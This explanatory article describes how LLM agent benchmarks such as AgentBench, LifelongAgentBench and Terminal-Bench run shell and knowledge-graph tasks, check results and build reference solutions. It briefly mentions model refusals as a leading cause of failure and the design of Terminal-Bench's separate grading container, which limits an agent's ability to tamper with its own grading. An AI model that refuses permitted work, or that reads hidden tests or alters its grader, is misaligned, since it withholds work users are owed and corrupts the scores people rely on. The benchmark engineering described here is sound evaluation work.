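# How LLM agents are benchmarked on multi-step shell tasks and knowledge-graph questions with ground-truth action sequences

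## What the agent, the shell and the knowledge graph are

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that works in a loop with another system, called its environment. The model writes an action as text, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next action. Since 2023 researchers have built benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring) to measure how well agents do this, and two environments recur in them. One is a Linux operating system, which the agent controls by issuing commands. The other is a knowledge graph, a large database of linked facts, which the agent searches with a few query tools. Most tasks have a ground-truth action sequence, a recorded list of commands or tool calls meant to solve the task.

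*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including an operating system and a knowledge graph. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) kept those two and a database, and fixed the order of the tasks to test whether an agent does better when it can look back on its earlier successes. Terminal-Bench covers only the terminal, with tasks that range from configuring a network to building the Linux kernel from source. It launched with 80 tasks on 19 May 2025, according to its *News*. Version 3.0 had 74 tasks in seven domains, and by August 2026 the benchmark had reached version 4.0.

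### The loop of action and observation

Before each shell task in AgentBench, the model reads a short worked example that asks how many files are in the directory `/etc`. The agent first runs `ls /etc`, which lists the directory, but the list is too long and the environment cuts it off. The agent then runs `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, which prints one name per line and counts the lines. It gets 220 and gives that as its answer, which ends the episode (one attempt at one task). The count includes subdirectories such as `cron.hourly`, so 220 is correct only if "files" includes directories. The agent chose its second command based on the output of the first, which a program that writes its whole script in advance cannot do.

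The usual formal description of the loop is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, define one for coding tasks with these parts:

- a set of instructions $\mathcal{U}$, written in ordinary language;
- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, where a state is the whole condition of the environment (on a Linux machine, every file, account and running process);
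- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, here any piece of code plus a special "submit" action;
- a set of observations $\mathcal{O}$, the text that comes back after an action;
- a transition function $T: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \mathcal{S}$, which gives the next state;
- a reward function $R: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to [0,1]$.

At step $t$ the agent issues an action $a_t$, the state changes from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives an observation $o_{t+1}$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the full state. For example, a command prints a few lines about a machine that holds thousands of files, and a graph query returns a small part of a database with billions of facts. When the agent submits, the episode ends and the benchmark computes a single reward from the final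 state, $r = R(s_T, \text{submit})$.

Zheng and colleagues use nearly the same model and allow only two rewards, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Over $n$ tasks the aim is to find the policy $\pi$, the agent's rule for choosing actions, that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r^{(i)}\right].$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this sum is the expected number of solved tasks, and dividing it by $n$ gives the expected success rate. An agent that meets eight of nine requirements gets 0, the same as an agent that did nothing, and an agent that reaches the goal by a roundabout route gets 1, the same as one that took a direct route. Zheng and colleagues simplify the formula by writing the policy as a function of the latest observation, but their software gives the model the history of actions and observations as text, so the agent can use everything it has read so far in the episode.

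### A shell, its commands and their traces

A shell is a program that interprets typed commands and has the operating system carry them out. Bash is the most common one on Linux. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the shell from the terminal, which is the layer that handles text input and output, and from the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the machine. An agent can therefore use a shell without a terminal window. AgentBench's harness extracts a block of Bash code from the model's reply and runs it. Terminus, a deliberately simple agent from the Terminal-Bench team, sends keystrokes to a terminal session instead. In both designs the environment returns text, the form of input that language models handle best.

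*NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) breaks a shell command into a utility, option flags and arguments. In `grep -l "TODO" *.java`, the utility is `grep`, which searches files for a piece of text. The flag `-l` makes it print only the names of matching files, and the arguments are the text to look for and the files to search. A vertical bar between two commands feeds the output of the first into the second, as in the counting example above.

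Every command also returns a number when it ends, its exit code. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash manual, gives the range as 0 to 255, with 0 for success and anything else for failure. The many nonzero codes allow for different kinds of failure. Code 127, for instance, means that the shell could not find the command. An exit code doesn't show whether the task was done correctly. `chmod 777 notes.txt` opens the file to every user on the machine and returns 0, even if the instruction was to make the file private.

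Many shell tasks depend on who may do what with a file. A Linux machine has user accounts and groups, which are named lists of accounts. GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits* lists three kinds of permission for a file, which are read, write and execute. For a directory, reading means listing the contents, and writing means creating or removing files inside. Each file or directory has separate permissions for its owner, the members of its group and everyone else. GNU's *Numeric Modes* explains the usual shorthand, which uses one digit for each of these three sets of permissions. Each digit is a sum in which read counts as 4, write as 2 and execute as 1. Mode 640 lets the owner read and write (4 + 2), lets the group read, and gives everyone else no access. Mode 770 gives the owner and the group full access and everyone else none.

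One task in LifelongAgentBench puts these pieces together. The agent has to create a group called `devteam`, add three users to it, create a directory `/var/devteam_projects` that only the group can access, and write a log file with the group's details. With the three accounts already in place, these commands would do it:

```
groupadd devteam
usermod -aG devteam user1
usermod -aG devteam user2
usermod -aG devteam user3
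mkdir /var/devteam_projects
chgrp devteam /var/devteam_projects
chmod 770 /var/devteam_projects
grep devteam /etc/group | tee /var/devteam_projects/group.log
```

The `usermod` lines add the users to the group, `chgrp` assigns the directory to the group, and the last line copies the group's entry from the system's list of groups into a log. The group must exist before `chgrp` runs, or `chgrp` fails with a non-zero exit code. Some of the other steps can be reordered. For example, the directory could be created first, and `mkdir -m 770` would create it and set its permissions with one command. The log file's name is a guess, since the instruction gives none.

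An agent that can manage accounts and permissions can also damage the machine, so these benchmarks run each task in a container, an isolated and disposable copy of an operating system. The usual software for this is Docker, which starts containers from a stored image. Changes made during one task could affect the next, and Zheng and colleagues found it difficult to undo them all, so they destroy the container after each shell task and start a new one from the original image.

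### Entities, relations and Freebase

A knowledge graph holds its facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. Zhang and Tsuda (2026), in *SAGA*, write a graph as $\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T})$, with $\mathcal{E}$ for the entities (people, places, storms), $\mathcal{P}$ for the relations, which they call properties, and $\mathcal{T}$ for the triples. The object of a triple can be another entity or a plain value such as a date. Here is a toy graph of five facts, with simplified names:

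| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Dolly (2008) | category | Category 2 |
| Hurricane Dolly (2008) | affected area | Texas |
| Hurricane Alex (2010) | category | Category 2 |
| Hurricane Arthur (2014) | category | Category 2 |
| Hurricane Sandy (2012) | category | Category 3 |

Answering "Which area did Hurricane Dolly affect?" requires following one link, from Dolly to Texas. "Which other storms were in the same category as Hurricane Dolly?" requires two, because no single triple contains the answer. The agent has to go from Dolly to Category 2, then to the other storms that link to Category 2.

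SPARQL is the standard language for putting such questions to a graph. In a simplified form, leaving out the declarations that a real query would need, the second question becomes:

```
SELECT ?storm WHERE {
  :Hurricane_Dolly :category ?cat .
  ?storm :category ?cat .
  FILTER (?storm != :Hurricane_Dolly)
}
```

Names with a question mark are unknowns. The database finds every set of values for them that makes both patterns true, and the last condition excludes Dolly from its own list of companions.

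The example simplifies a question in LifelongAgentBench that asks for the most recently formed cyclone in Dolly's category, which requires comparing dates after following the two links. Its facts come from Freebase, the graph behind the knowledge-graph tasks in both AgentBench and LifelongAgentBench. Metaweb opened Freebase to the public in 2007 as a database that anyone could add to. Google bought Metaweb in 2010 and took the site offline in 2016, but copies of the data remain in use. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, put its size at 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, and chose it for their own question set because it was still among the largest public graphs and people had curated it. A frozen graph is also convenient for a benchmark because the same query returns the same answer every year, even if the correct answer in the real world has changed.

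Real Freebase is much less readable than the toy graph. Dolly's identifier there is `m.04dn799`. The link from a storm to its category is `meteorology.tropical_cyclone.category`, and the link back is `meteorology.tropical_cyclone_category.tropical_cyclones`. An agent could hardly guess these names, and the full list is too long to show it. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the agent small tools to use instead of writing SPARQL. One tool lists the relations attached to an entity, and another follows a chosen relation and returns the result as a variable, a label such as #0 that stands for a set of entities. The two-link question takes four calls: list Dolly's relations, follow the category link to get #0, list the relations of #0, and follow the link back to the storms to get #1.

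### F1 and exact set match

The answer to a graph question is a set, and a set can be partly right. Suppose the right answer is {A, B}, with A for Alex and B for Arthur, and the agent returns {A, B, C}, where C is Dolly herself, whom it forgot to leave out. Two of the three returned entities are right, a precision of 2/3. Both of the right entities are there, a recall of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and for a returned set $\hat{A}$ and a right set $A^*$ it comes to

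$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|\hat{A} \cap A^*|}{|\hat{A}| + |A^*|} = \frac{2 \times 2}{3 + 2} = 0.8.$$

Exact set match gives 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0. An agent that returned only Alex would get an F1 of about 0.67 and an exact match of 0. Benchmarks average these scores over all their questions. For the knowledge graph, Liu and colleagues use F1 as the main measure and also report exact match. They score each shell task only as correct or wrong.

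### From translation to interaction

Both kinds of task began as translation. Lin and colleagues collected 9,305 pairs of an English sentence and a one-line Bash command, and systems had to produce the command from the sentence. One request can have several correct commands, and they list three for finding Java files that contain "TODO". No program can decide in general whether two Bash commands do the same thing, so they paid three freelancers to judge the systems' output and took the majority vote. They also considered running both commands in a virtual environment and comparing the outcomes, but left this for future work.

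InterCode did this in 2023. Yang and colleagues took 200 commands from NL2Bash and adapted most of them to purpose-built file systems in Docker containers. They let an agent try commands over several turns, then compared its output and file changes with those of the reference command. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a terminal benchmark, classes InterCode as single-turn, but this is true of only one of the conditions Yang and colleagues tested. In the others, the agent sees the result of each command and can correct itself. AgentBench followed later in 2023 with 144 shell tasks of its own, about half of them written or collected by people and most of the others generated by GPT-4.

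Systems for answering knowledge-graph questions translated each question into a logical form, a formal expression of its meaning that a database can execute. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability* (2022) still describes the task as learning a function from a question to an equivalent logical form, in its case SPARQL. Early systems fitted the parsed question into fixed query templates. Gu and colleagues provided data for learned translators with GrailQA, a set of 64,331 questions, each paired with its logical form. AgentBench then turned questions from GrailQA and two similar datasets into tasks for an agent with tools.

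Later agents write SPARQL again, but in small steps. Zhang and Tsuda's agent searches for entities, inspects their neighbours, runs partial queries and revises them based on the results. Agents of this general kind outperformed the template systems at the first international TEXT2SPARQL challenge, according to *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026).

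## How a task runs, from set-up to verdict

### A shell task in AgentBench

Liu and colleagues build each AgentBench shell task from up to six parts:

| Part | Role in the episode |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Describes the problem to the agent in ordinary language |
| Container image | Supplies the operating system from which the container starts |
| Initialization script (optional) | Runs in the container before the agent's shell exists |
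| Start script (optional) | Runs in the agent's shell before the first turn |
| Checking pipeline | Decides afterwards whether the agent succeeded |
| Example script (optional) | Holds a reference solution, which the developers run only to test the task itself |

The initialization script creates whatever the task needs, such as user accounts or files. In one AgentBench task, for example, the agent must make all the files in a directory read-only except the user's own, so the directory must already contain files with different owners. The start script runs later, in the same shell that the agent takes over, so it can also change things that last only for one session, such as the current directory or a variable's value.

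Once both scripts have run, the agent reads the instruction and takes its first turn. In each turn it writes a line of reasoning and exactly one of three actions. `bash` runs a block of code, which must not wait for keyboard input, `finish` declares the task done, and `answer(...)` submits an answer. Liu and colleagues also group `finish` and `answer` as a single action, commit, because both end the episode. An agent has eight rounds by default, but it can run far more than eight commands because each block can contain many.

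How the agent should end a task depends on the task's type. In a question task, the agent has to find something out, such as how many users have a home directory outside `/home`, and submit the answer. In an operation task, it has to change the machine and then only needs to use `finish`.

### The checking chain

The checking pipeline handles both types of task with one mechanism. It is a list of scripts $f_1, f_2, \dots, f_n$ that run in order. If $o_0$ stands for the agent's answer and $o_k$ for the output of script $f_k$, then

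$$o_k = f_k(o_0, o_1, \dots, o_{k-1}).$$

Each script receives the agent's answer and everything the earlier scripts printed. The verdict depends on the scripts' exit codes, not what they print, and the agent succeeds only if all $n$ scripts exit with code 0.

In another AgentBench task, the agent must count the non-empty directories inside `/etc`. Two scripts would be enough to check its answer. Script $f_1$ counts them on the machine and prints the result, say 97, which becomes $o_1$. Script $f_2$ receives the agent's answer $o_0$ together with $o_1$, and exits with 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. The task's author never has to write down the correct count, and the scripts still work if a new version of the image has a different number of directories.

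In an operation task the agent submits no answer, so the scripts have to inspect the machine. For a task that asks the agent to make `notes.txt` private, one line could do it:

```
test "$(stat -c %a notes.txt)" = "600"
```

Here `stat` prints the file's permission mode, and `test` exits with 0 if the mode is 600, meaning that only the owner can read and write the file. A script like this can miss errors that its author didn't anticipate.

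### Fresh containers and a fixed order

LifelongAgentBench runs a shell task in much the same way, but with one evaluation script instead of the chain. Zheng and colleagues divide an environment's work among a few standard methods. For a shell task, `reset` creates the container and returns the goal, `interact` runs the agent's commands and returns their output, and `complete` judges the result and destroys the container. OpenJarvis' *lifelong_agent_env*, an independent re-implementation, follows the same sequence. It starts a container, runs the set-up commands, passes the agent's commands to the container, then runs the evaluation commands and counts the task as passed only if they exit with 0.

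Destroying the container after each task is the safe way to keep tasks apart, but it takes time. LifelongAgentBench's database environment keeps one container for a whole run and only deletes the tables after each task, because starting a new MySQL server every time would be slow. The problem is worse in WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, where each website container takes about a minute to start. Its developers therefore recommend starting the containers once and running the tasks in an order meant to prevent interference. Zheng and colleagues object that the goals alone don't show whether two tasks will interfere, because an agent may take actions its goal doesn't require. The objection applies even more to a shell, where one careless `rm` or `chmod` can affect the whole machine.

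The benchmarks also differ in how they schedule tasks. AgentBench runs them in parallel, using a scheduling algorithm to assign tasks to free workers. This works as long as the tasks are independent. In LifelongAgentBench, the agent may see its own earlier successes in the prompt, so the order of the tasks determines which examples are available to it. The framework therefore runs tasks one at a time in a fixed order, and it saves the record of each to disk so that a crash loses at most one task. Since every shell task starts on a clean machine, the agent's experience carries over only as text in the prompt.

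### The layout of a Terminal-Bench task

Terminal-Bench 2.0 appeared in November 2025 with 89 tasks. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists four components for each: an instruction, a container environment, a set of tests and an oracle solution, which is the benchmark's name for its reference solution. The tasks run in a program called Harbor, which came out at the same time. Harbor's *Overview* gives the layout of a task directory:

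```
instruction.md
task.toml
environment/
    Dockerfile
solution/
    solve.sh
tests/
    test.sh
```

The `Dockerfile` defines the container image, and `task.toml` holds the settings. An example in Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* allows 120 seconds for the agent and another 120 for the tests, with one processor and 2 GB of memory. After the agent's attempt, `test.sh` checks the result and writes a number to a reward file. In most Terminal-Bench tasks, this script runs pytest, a testing tool for Python, and writes 1 if pytest exits with code 0, or 0 if it exits with any other code. The verdict therefore comes from an exit code, as in AgentBench. Harbor also accepts rewards between 0 and 1, and it can split a long task into steps, each with its own instruction, tests and solution.

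An agent with a shell may be able to read any file in its container, so the tests and the solution must not be there while it works. Terminal-Bench's *Tasks* describes the original format, in which one directory held the container files, the solution and the tests. This made it easy to copy the tests into the image by accident, and Harbor's developers found that task authors sometimes did. Harbor keeps everything that goes into the image in `environment/` and copies the tests in only at run time. It copies the solution only for the "Oracle agent", a stand-in that runs the recorded solution.

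Since version 3.0, released in July 2026, Terminal-Bench has run the tests in a second container. Harbor downloads the files that the agent produced, such as a database snapshot or a compiled program, and uploads them to the container with the tests. This gives an agent far fewer ways to tamper with its own grading and lets the developers regrade old attempts after they correct a test. Since Terminal-Bench 4.0, a change in the first digit of the version number means that agents have to run the tasks again, and a change in the second means that the stored results only need regrading. Version 4.1.0, which Terminal-Bench's run instructions now name, should therefore differ from 4.0 only in how it grades. Using a second container makes some kinds of task harder to grade. A list of groups or a running process is part of the live machine, so the tests can check it only if someone first saves it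 to a file.

Containers isolate tasks from one another, but not from changes on the internet. Merrill and Shaw (2025), in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, describe a version 1.0 task that required downloading a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day could fail the next. Version 2.0 had the same problem. Terminal-Bench (2026) revised 28 of its 89 tasks for version 2.1, including nine that had broken because something outside the container had changed.

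### Real machines and emulated ones

In all three benchmarks, the agent's commands run on a real Linux system. AgentBench uses an Ubuntu container, although its prompt says the user will "play the role" of the operating system, which could suggest that the output is made up.

Other tests of tool use emulate the machine with a short program that keeps a tree of file names and contents in memory and offers shell-like functions such as `ls`, `mkdir` and `mv`. The emulation starts instantly and is easy to reset and inspect, but it can do only what its programmer wrote. If it doesn't support groups, nobody can pose the `devteam` task in it. An agent in a container can write a Python script, install a program, start a background process or join commands in ways that the task's author never considered. It can reach a correct result in many more ways, so a checker that requires one particular list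 of calls will reject correct work more often on a real machine than in an emulation with ten functions.

### A knowledge-graph episode

A graph task has no set-up scripts, since all questions use the same database and the agent only reads from it. Liu and colleagues host Freebase on a database server called Virtuoso and give the agent seven tools for querying it. The agent receives a question, the entities it mentions and descriptions of the tools. Because the entities are given, the agent doesn't have to work out which of several people or places with the same name is meant.

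| Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `get_relations` | An entity or variable | The names of the relations attached to it |
| `get_neighbors` | An entity or variable, and a relation | A new variable for all entities that the relation leads to |
| `intersection` | Two variables of the same type | A new variable for the entities in both |
| `get_attributes` | A variable | The names of its numerical attributes |
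| `argmax` | A variable and an attribute | A new variable for the entity with the highest value |
| `argmin` | A variable and an attribute | A new variable for the entity with the lowest value |
| `count` | A variable | The number of entities in it |

The agent may call `get_neighbors` only after calling `get_relations` to see which relations exist, and may call `argmax` or `argmin` only after calling `get_attributes`.

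`get_relations` returns its full list because the agent needs a relation's exact name for its next call, but the tools return sets of entities only as variables. Zheng and colleagues, who adopted this design, store each variable with the SPARQL query that produced it. The agent can then pass a variable such as #0 to another tool without copying out what may be thousands of entities, which makes it practical to follow several links in a row.

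The drawback is that the agent never sees what is in a set. It learns the entities' type, for example that they are rocket engines, but not their names, so it can't notice that an answer looks absurd. The agent also has no tool for removing an entity from a set. In LifelongAgentBench's question about the most recently formed cyclone in Hurricane Dolly's category, for example, the set of storms that the agent passes to `argmax` still contains Dolly.

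Liu and colleagues found that without an example, models produced hardly anything relevant. Their prompt therefore includes a complete demonstration, for the question of who designed the bipropellant rocket engine that uses kerosene and a gas-generator cycle. (A bipropellant engine burns a fuel with a separate oxidiser, and in a gas-generator cycle a small share of the propellant drives the pumps.) The two entities given are "Gas-generator cycle" and "Kerosene". The demonstration takes seven calls:

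| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `get_relations(Gas-generator cycle)` | Five relations, among them `spaceflight.rocket_engine_cycle.rocket_engines` |
| `get_neighbors(Gas-generator cycle, spaceflight.rocket_engine_cycle.rocket_engines)` | #0, a set of bipropellant rocket engines |
| `get_relations(Kerosene)` | Three relations, among them the same one |
| `get_neighbors(Kerosene, spaceflight.rocket_engine_cycle.rocket_engines)` | #1, another set of such engines |
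| `intersection(#0, #1)` | #2, the engines in both sets |
| `get_relations(#2)` | Four relations: manufacturer, designer, design period and status |
| `get_neighbors(#2, spaceflight.rocket_engine.designed_by)` | #3, a set of rocket engine designers |

The agent then writes "Final Answer: #3" and the episode ends. The benchmark looks up which designers #3 contains only after this point and compares them with the recorded answer, so the agent never learns their names. Parts of the demonstration look invented, because kerosene is a fuel but the agent finds its engines through a relation for engine cycles. This matters little, since the example is meant to teach the format and the order of the calls.

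An agent may take at most 15 actions, one at a time. Following a link normally takes two actions, one to list the relations and one to choose among them. The rocket question has three links and one intersection, so the demonstrated path takes seven actions and leaves eight for mistakes. Liu and colleagues kept only questions that need at least five actions.

All this requires a running copy of Freebase. Without one, OpenJarvis warns the user that it is running in a degraded mode and emulates the tools' replies from the ground-truth action sequence. That sequence covers only one path through the graph, so it lacks the replies an agent needs if it takes a different valid path.

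### How an episode can end

Most endings have nothing to do with whether the agent solved the task. Liu and colleagues sort them into five types, and Zheng and colleagues use similar labels:

| What happens | AgentBench | LifelongAgentBench |
|---|---|---|
| The agent commits, rightly or wrongly | Complete | `completed` |
| Its reply breaks the required format | Invalid Format | `agent_validation_failed` |
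| The format is right but the action is not allowed | Invalid Action | No separate label |
| It runs out of turns | Task Limit Exceeded | `task_limit_reached` |
| The history grows too long for the model to read | Context Limit Exceeded | `agent_context_limit` |
| The container, the model or the framework crashes | No separate label | Four labels for different errors |

AgentBench also counts an agent as having exceeded the task limit if it repeats itself for many turns. A formatting error can be enough to fail a task. In the AgentBench shell loop, a reply that contains none of the three actions ends the episode immediately, and the checking scripts do not run. Zheng and colleagues describe a database agent that failed a task because it left out the marks around the code block, even though its command to insert a record was exactly right.

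The limits are somewhat arbitrary. Liu and colleagues estimate that a shell problem takes 8 turns and a graph question 15. These estimates equal the limits, so they look more like budgets than measurements of how long the tasks take.

Terminal-Bench limits time instead of turns. This suits an agent that has to wait for a program to compile, but the result depends on the speed of the machine, the model and the harness. Eight of the tasks corrected in version 2.1 had allowed too little time or computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that, with the same OpenAI model, replacing OpenAI's Codex harness with Terminus 2, the current version of the Terminal-Bench team's simple agent, lowered accuracy on version 2.1 by up to 29.9 percentage points. A larger budget per task closed the gap, so Terminus 2, the slower harness, had mostly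 been running out of time.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 introduced a uniform time limit of eight hours. The developers set this limit, and those on processors and memory, by running the tasks with far more resources than the agents needed and then choosing settings that did not affect the scores. According to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, they also removed eight tasks from version 3.0, leaving 66. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model and replies that exceed its maximum output length. Since version 3.0, the agent is also told its time limit at the start, which lets it plan.

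### An agent that never says it has finished

Eight commands solve the `devteam` task. Suppose an agent runs them correctly, one per round, under a limit of eight rounds. After the last command, the group, the directory and the log file are all correct, but the agent has no round left to signal that it has finished.

This agent fails under AgentBench's rules. Liu and colleagues state that a model which exceeds the round limit has not solved the problem, and their loop runs the checking scripts only after `finish` or `answer`, so the machine is never checked. LifelongAgentBench also stops the agent at the limit, but it runs the evaluation script regardless of why the agent stopped. The machine is in the correct state, so the script returns 0 and the agent succeeds. OpenJarvis implements the same rule, evaluating the end state after every episode.

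Zheng and colleagues are not quite consistent about whether an agent must commit a final answer to pass. Their formal definition grants the reward when the agent submits one, but their list of outcomes includes agents that reached the limit without committing an answer and still counted as correct because the database was in the right state. In one of their error cases, however, a database agent failed after being asked to raise the hourly pay of certain security staff by 15%. It worked out the average rate, found the five rows that qualified, updated them, and was about to check its work when it reached the limit. Zheng and colleagues call its operations "logically sound and correct" and attribute the failure to the missing commit. By the rule in their list of outcomes, the framework should have compared the table with the reference table and passed the agent if the two matched. Perhaps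 they did not match, for a reason that Zheng and colleagues overlooked, or perhaps the agent did have to commit an answer.

The choice of rule matters only for operation tasks, because an agent that never answers a question gives the checker nothing to compare. Another of Zheng and colleagues' database agents got the right totals with its first query, then kept rewriting the query until its turns ran out, trying to fix a sorting problem that didn't exist. It fails under either rule, as does a graph agent that produces the right variable but never names it as its answer.

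AgentBench's strictness has some merit, because a person who hands a job to an agent needs to know when it is over, and an agent that can't tell may keep changing a machine that was already right. But the instruction in the `devteam` task specifies a group, a directory and a log, and all three exist. The strict rule also penalises habits that have little to do with knowing when to stop. The agent would have passed under AgentBench's rules if it had put two of its commands into one block, which would have left it a turn for `finish`.

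## How ground-truth action sequences are written

A ground-truth action sequence is the recorded solution to a task, and benchmarks use several names for it. Liu and colleagues call it an example script in AgentBench's shell tasks and a gold action sequence in its graph tasks. It is easy to confuse with the other material that comes with a task, so the table sorts this material for two LifelongAgentBench tasks, the `devteam` task and a question about how much talk-radio content a certain producer makes.

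| Material | `devteam` task | Talk-radio question |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up commands | Create the accounts `user1`, `user2` and `user3` | None |
| Ground-truth action sequence | Commands that create and fill the group, then make the directory and the log | Eight tool calls |
| Checker | A script that inspects the machine and returns an exit code | A comparison of the agent's answer with the correct one |
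| Correct answer | None, because the agent changes the machine | A number |
| Demonstration | A solved example of some other task, placed in the prompt | The same |

A demonstration also consists of correct actions, but the agent reads it before starting, while the ground-truth sequence stays hidden. The past successes that LifelongAgentBench adds to a prompt consist of the agent's own actions, including any unnecessary steps, so they are not ground truth either.

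### What a recorded solution is for

A recorded solution shows that the task can be done. *SkillsBench* (2026), a benchmark of how much packaged know-how helps agents, accepts a task only after its reference solution fully passes the checker. This run also tests the checker, because a rejection means that either the solution or the checker is wrong, and the task's author has to find out which.

In AgentBench's database tasks, the recorded solution also produces the target state. Liu and colleagues run the correct SQL statement on a table and store a hash of the result, a short code computed from the table's contents. After an episode, they hash the agent's table and compare the two codes. The agent can use any statements that produce the same table. But if the recorded statement is wrong, so is the target, and an agent that correctly completes the task will fail.

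Zheng and colleagues also derive each task's skill labels from the actions in its sequence, and for graph questions they use the sequence's length as a measure of difficulty. A benchmark can also score an agent by comparing its actions with the recorded ones, although many tasks have several correct sequences.

Any working action sequence is enough to show that a task is possible. A sequence used to measure difficulty must also have no wasted steps, and one used to label skills must rely on the abilities the task requires.

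### Solutions written by people

For the human-made half of AgentBench's shell tasks, Liu and colleagues began with 6,000 real Stack Overflow problems tagged "bash" or "shell", along with their solutions. They sorted the problems by number of likes, and eight annotators who had majored in programming picked out challenging ones. For each problem, an annotator wrote one or more instructions, a detailed description, the two set-up scripts and the checking pipeline. The team then cross-checked every task.

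This took about two hours per problem. If each of the 70 or so human-made tasks came from its own problem, the total was around 140 hours. That helps explain why the benchmark is small and why GPT-4 was used for most of the other tasks.

The list of what the annotators wrote doesn't include the example script, and the task format makes it optional, so some of these tasks may have no recorded solution. The annotators had the Stack Overflow answer, but it solved the original poster's problem on the poster's machine, and the new task may differ. For a task without an example script, the cross-check is the only evidence that the checker accepts correct work.

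People also wrote and verified the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is stricter and has a solution for every task. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* describes each solution as demonstrating "a valid approach", so other approaches may also be valid.

Another drawback of public sources is that a model may have read the Stack Overflow answers during training and could repeat a solution instead of working it out. Zheng and colleagues say they had a language model write new tasks to prevent such leakage.

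### Solutions written by models and filtered by running them

The tasks that GPT-4 wrote for AgentBench are mostly questions about the machine. Liu and colleagues filtered them in two steps:

1. Run the initialization script, and discard the task if the script exits with a code other than 0.
2. Run the example script and then the checking pipeline, and discard the task if the pipeline rejects the result.

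The filter removes tasks with broken set-up scripts and tasks whose solution and checker disagree, but it keeps tasks whose solution and checker share a mistake. Suppose the instruction asks for the number of regular files in `/etc`, but the solution and checker both count subdirectories too. They agree, so the task stays in, and an agent that counts correctly fails. Shared mistakes are likely when the same model writes all the parts of a task.

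The filter also misses checkers that are too lenient, since a script that always exits with 0 would pass the second step. Running the checker on the untouched machine too would catch this, because a good checker should report failure when nobody has done the task. The risk is smaller for questions than for operations, since an agent is unlikely to give the right number by accident.

Zheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write the command sequences for all the shell tasks in LifelongAgentBench from a fixed set of 29 Bash commands. They sorted the tasks into simple (1 to 4 commands), intermediate (5 to 8) and complex (9 to 12), and kept only 500 complex ones. They dropped the shorter tasks because seeing earlier successes had hardly helped agents with them in preliminary tests, which made them of little use for studying learning. The 500 tasks therefore don't represent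 what people usually do in a shell.

Validation scripts compared the commands' output with the expected results and used checksums to verify changes to files. People also reviewed 50 of the 500 tasks for logical consistency and practical relevance. Even if all 50 had been fine, up to about 6% of the whole set could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level. For the database tasks, DeepSeek-R1 generated 1,306 tasks, and Zheng and colleagues kept 500.

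### Synthetic terminal tasks in 2026

In 2026 several groups generated thousands of terminal tasks, most of them for training agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that the task's checker accepts. *CLI-Universe* (2026) distinguishes two strategies for generating tasks. In one, a language model writes tasks from a list of skills or domains. In the other, developers start from existing software, for example by collecting container environments from public code or breaking a working configuration for the agent to repair. A deliberately broken configuration has a built-in solution, which is to undo the change. *CLI-Universe* nevertheless finds that both strategies offer limited guarantees about the quality of the checkers.

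*LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) follows the first strategy. Its pipeline gives a model the start of a conversation about a domain such as networking, and the model writes the user's turn that comes next, which becomes the task. A feasibility check then keeps tasks that have a clear description, moderate complexity and available resources. Passing this check suggests that a task is feasible but does not prove it, as a recorded solution that runs would. *SETA* (2026) released more than 4,500 environments for the same purpose, each with its own checker.

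*T1* (2026) uses tasks that each have a reference solution the agent never sees. One of its three pools contains 37,484 tasks made with a method called RST. RST repeatedly extends an existing solution, adjusts the checker and the instruction to match, and runs each new task in a sandbox before using it as the seed for another. Because every task is built from a solution, this method is less likely to produce impossible tasks than one that begins with an instruction.

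In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write 13,565 tasks, each with a container definition, source files, an instruction and a set of tests. These parts do not include a recorded solution. The researchers skipped the usual but expensive step of having a strong model solve each task, and instead asked another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, to judge the drafts. It marked 76.4% as having a checker too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as revealing the answer in the files the agent starts with. It then repaired the faulty tasks, and a final spot-check confirmed that the containers could be built.

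These percentages come from one model's judgments, some of which may be wrong. Still, they suggest that weak checkers are far more common in machine-written tasks than AgentBench's filter could reveal, because a correct solution also passes a weak checker.

Ivison and colleagues also can't tell hard tasks from impossible ones, because the tasks have no recorded solutions. Gemini 3 Flash attempted each of 250 tasks eight times and solved 60% of them at least once. The other 40% may be difficult or broken. This matters little for training, because the software drops any task on which every attempt fails. Training on the repaired set raised a small open model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 29.6%, more than any of the 12 other datasets they tried. But in a benchmark, impossible tasks lower every agent's score by an unknown amount.

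### From logical forms to tool calls

For graph questions, both AgentBench and LifelongAgentBench get their sequences from logical forms that already exist. Zheng and colleagues tried to avoid purely machine-written questions here because these often lack practical relevance. They turned to GrailQA, whose questions Gu and colleagues had produced in this order:

1. A program generates a logical form from Freebase's classes and relations. It contains up to four relations and at most one function, such as a count or a superlative.
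2. A graduate student decides whether a real user might plausibly ask for this. The students approved 86.5%.
3. A student writes the question in English, and another student checks it.
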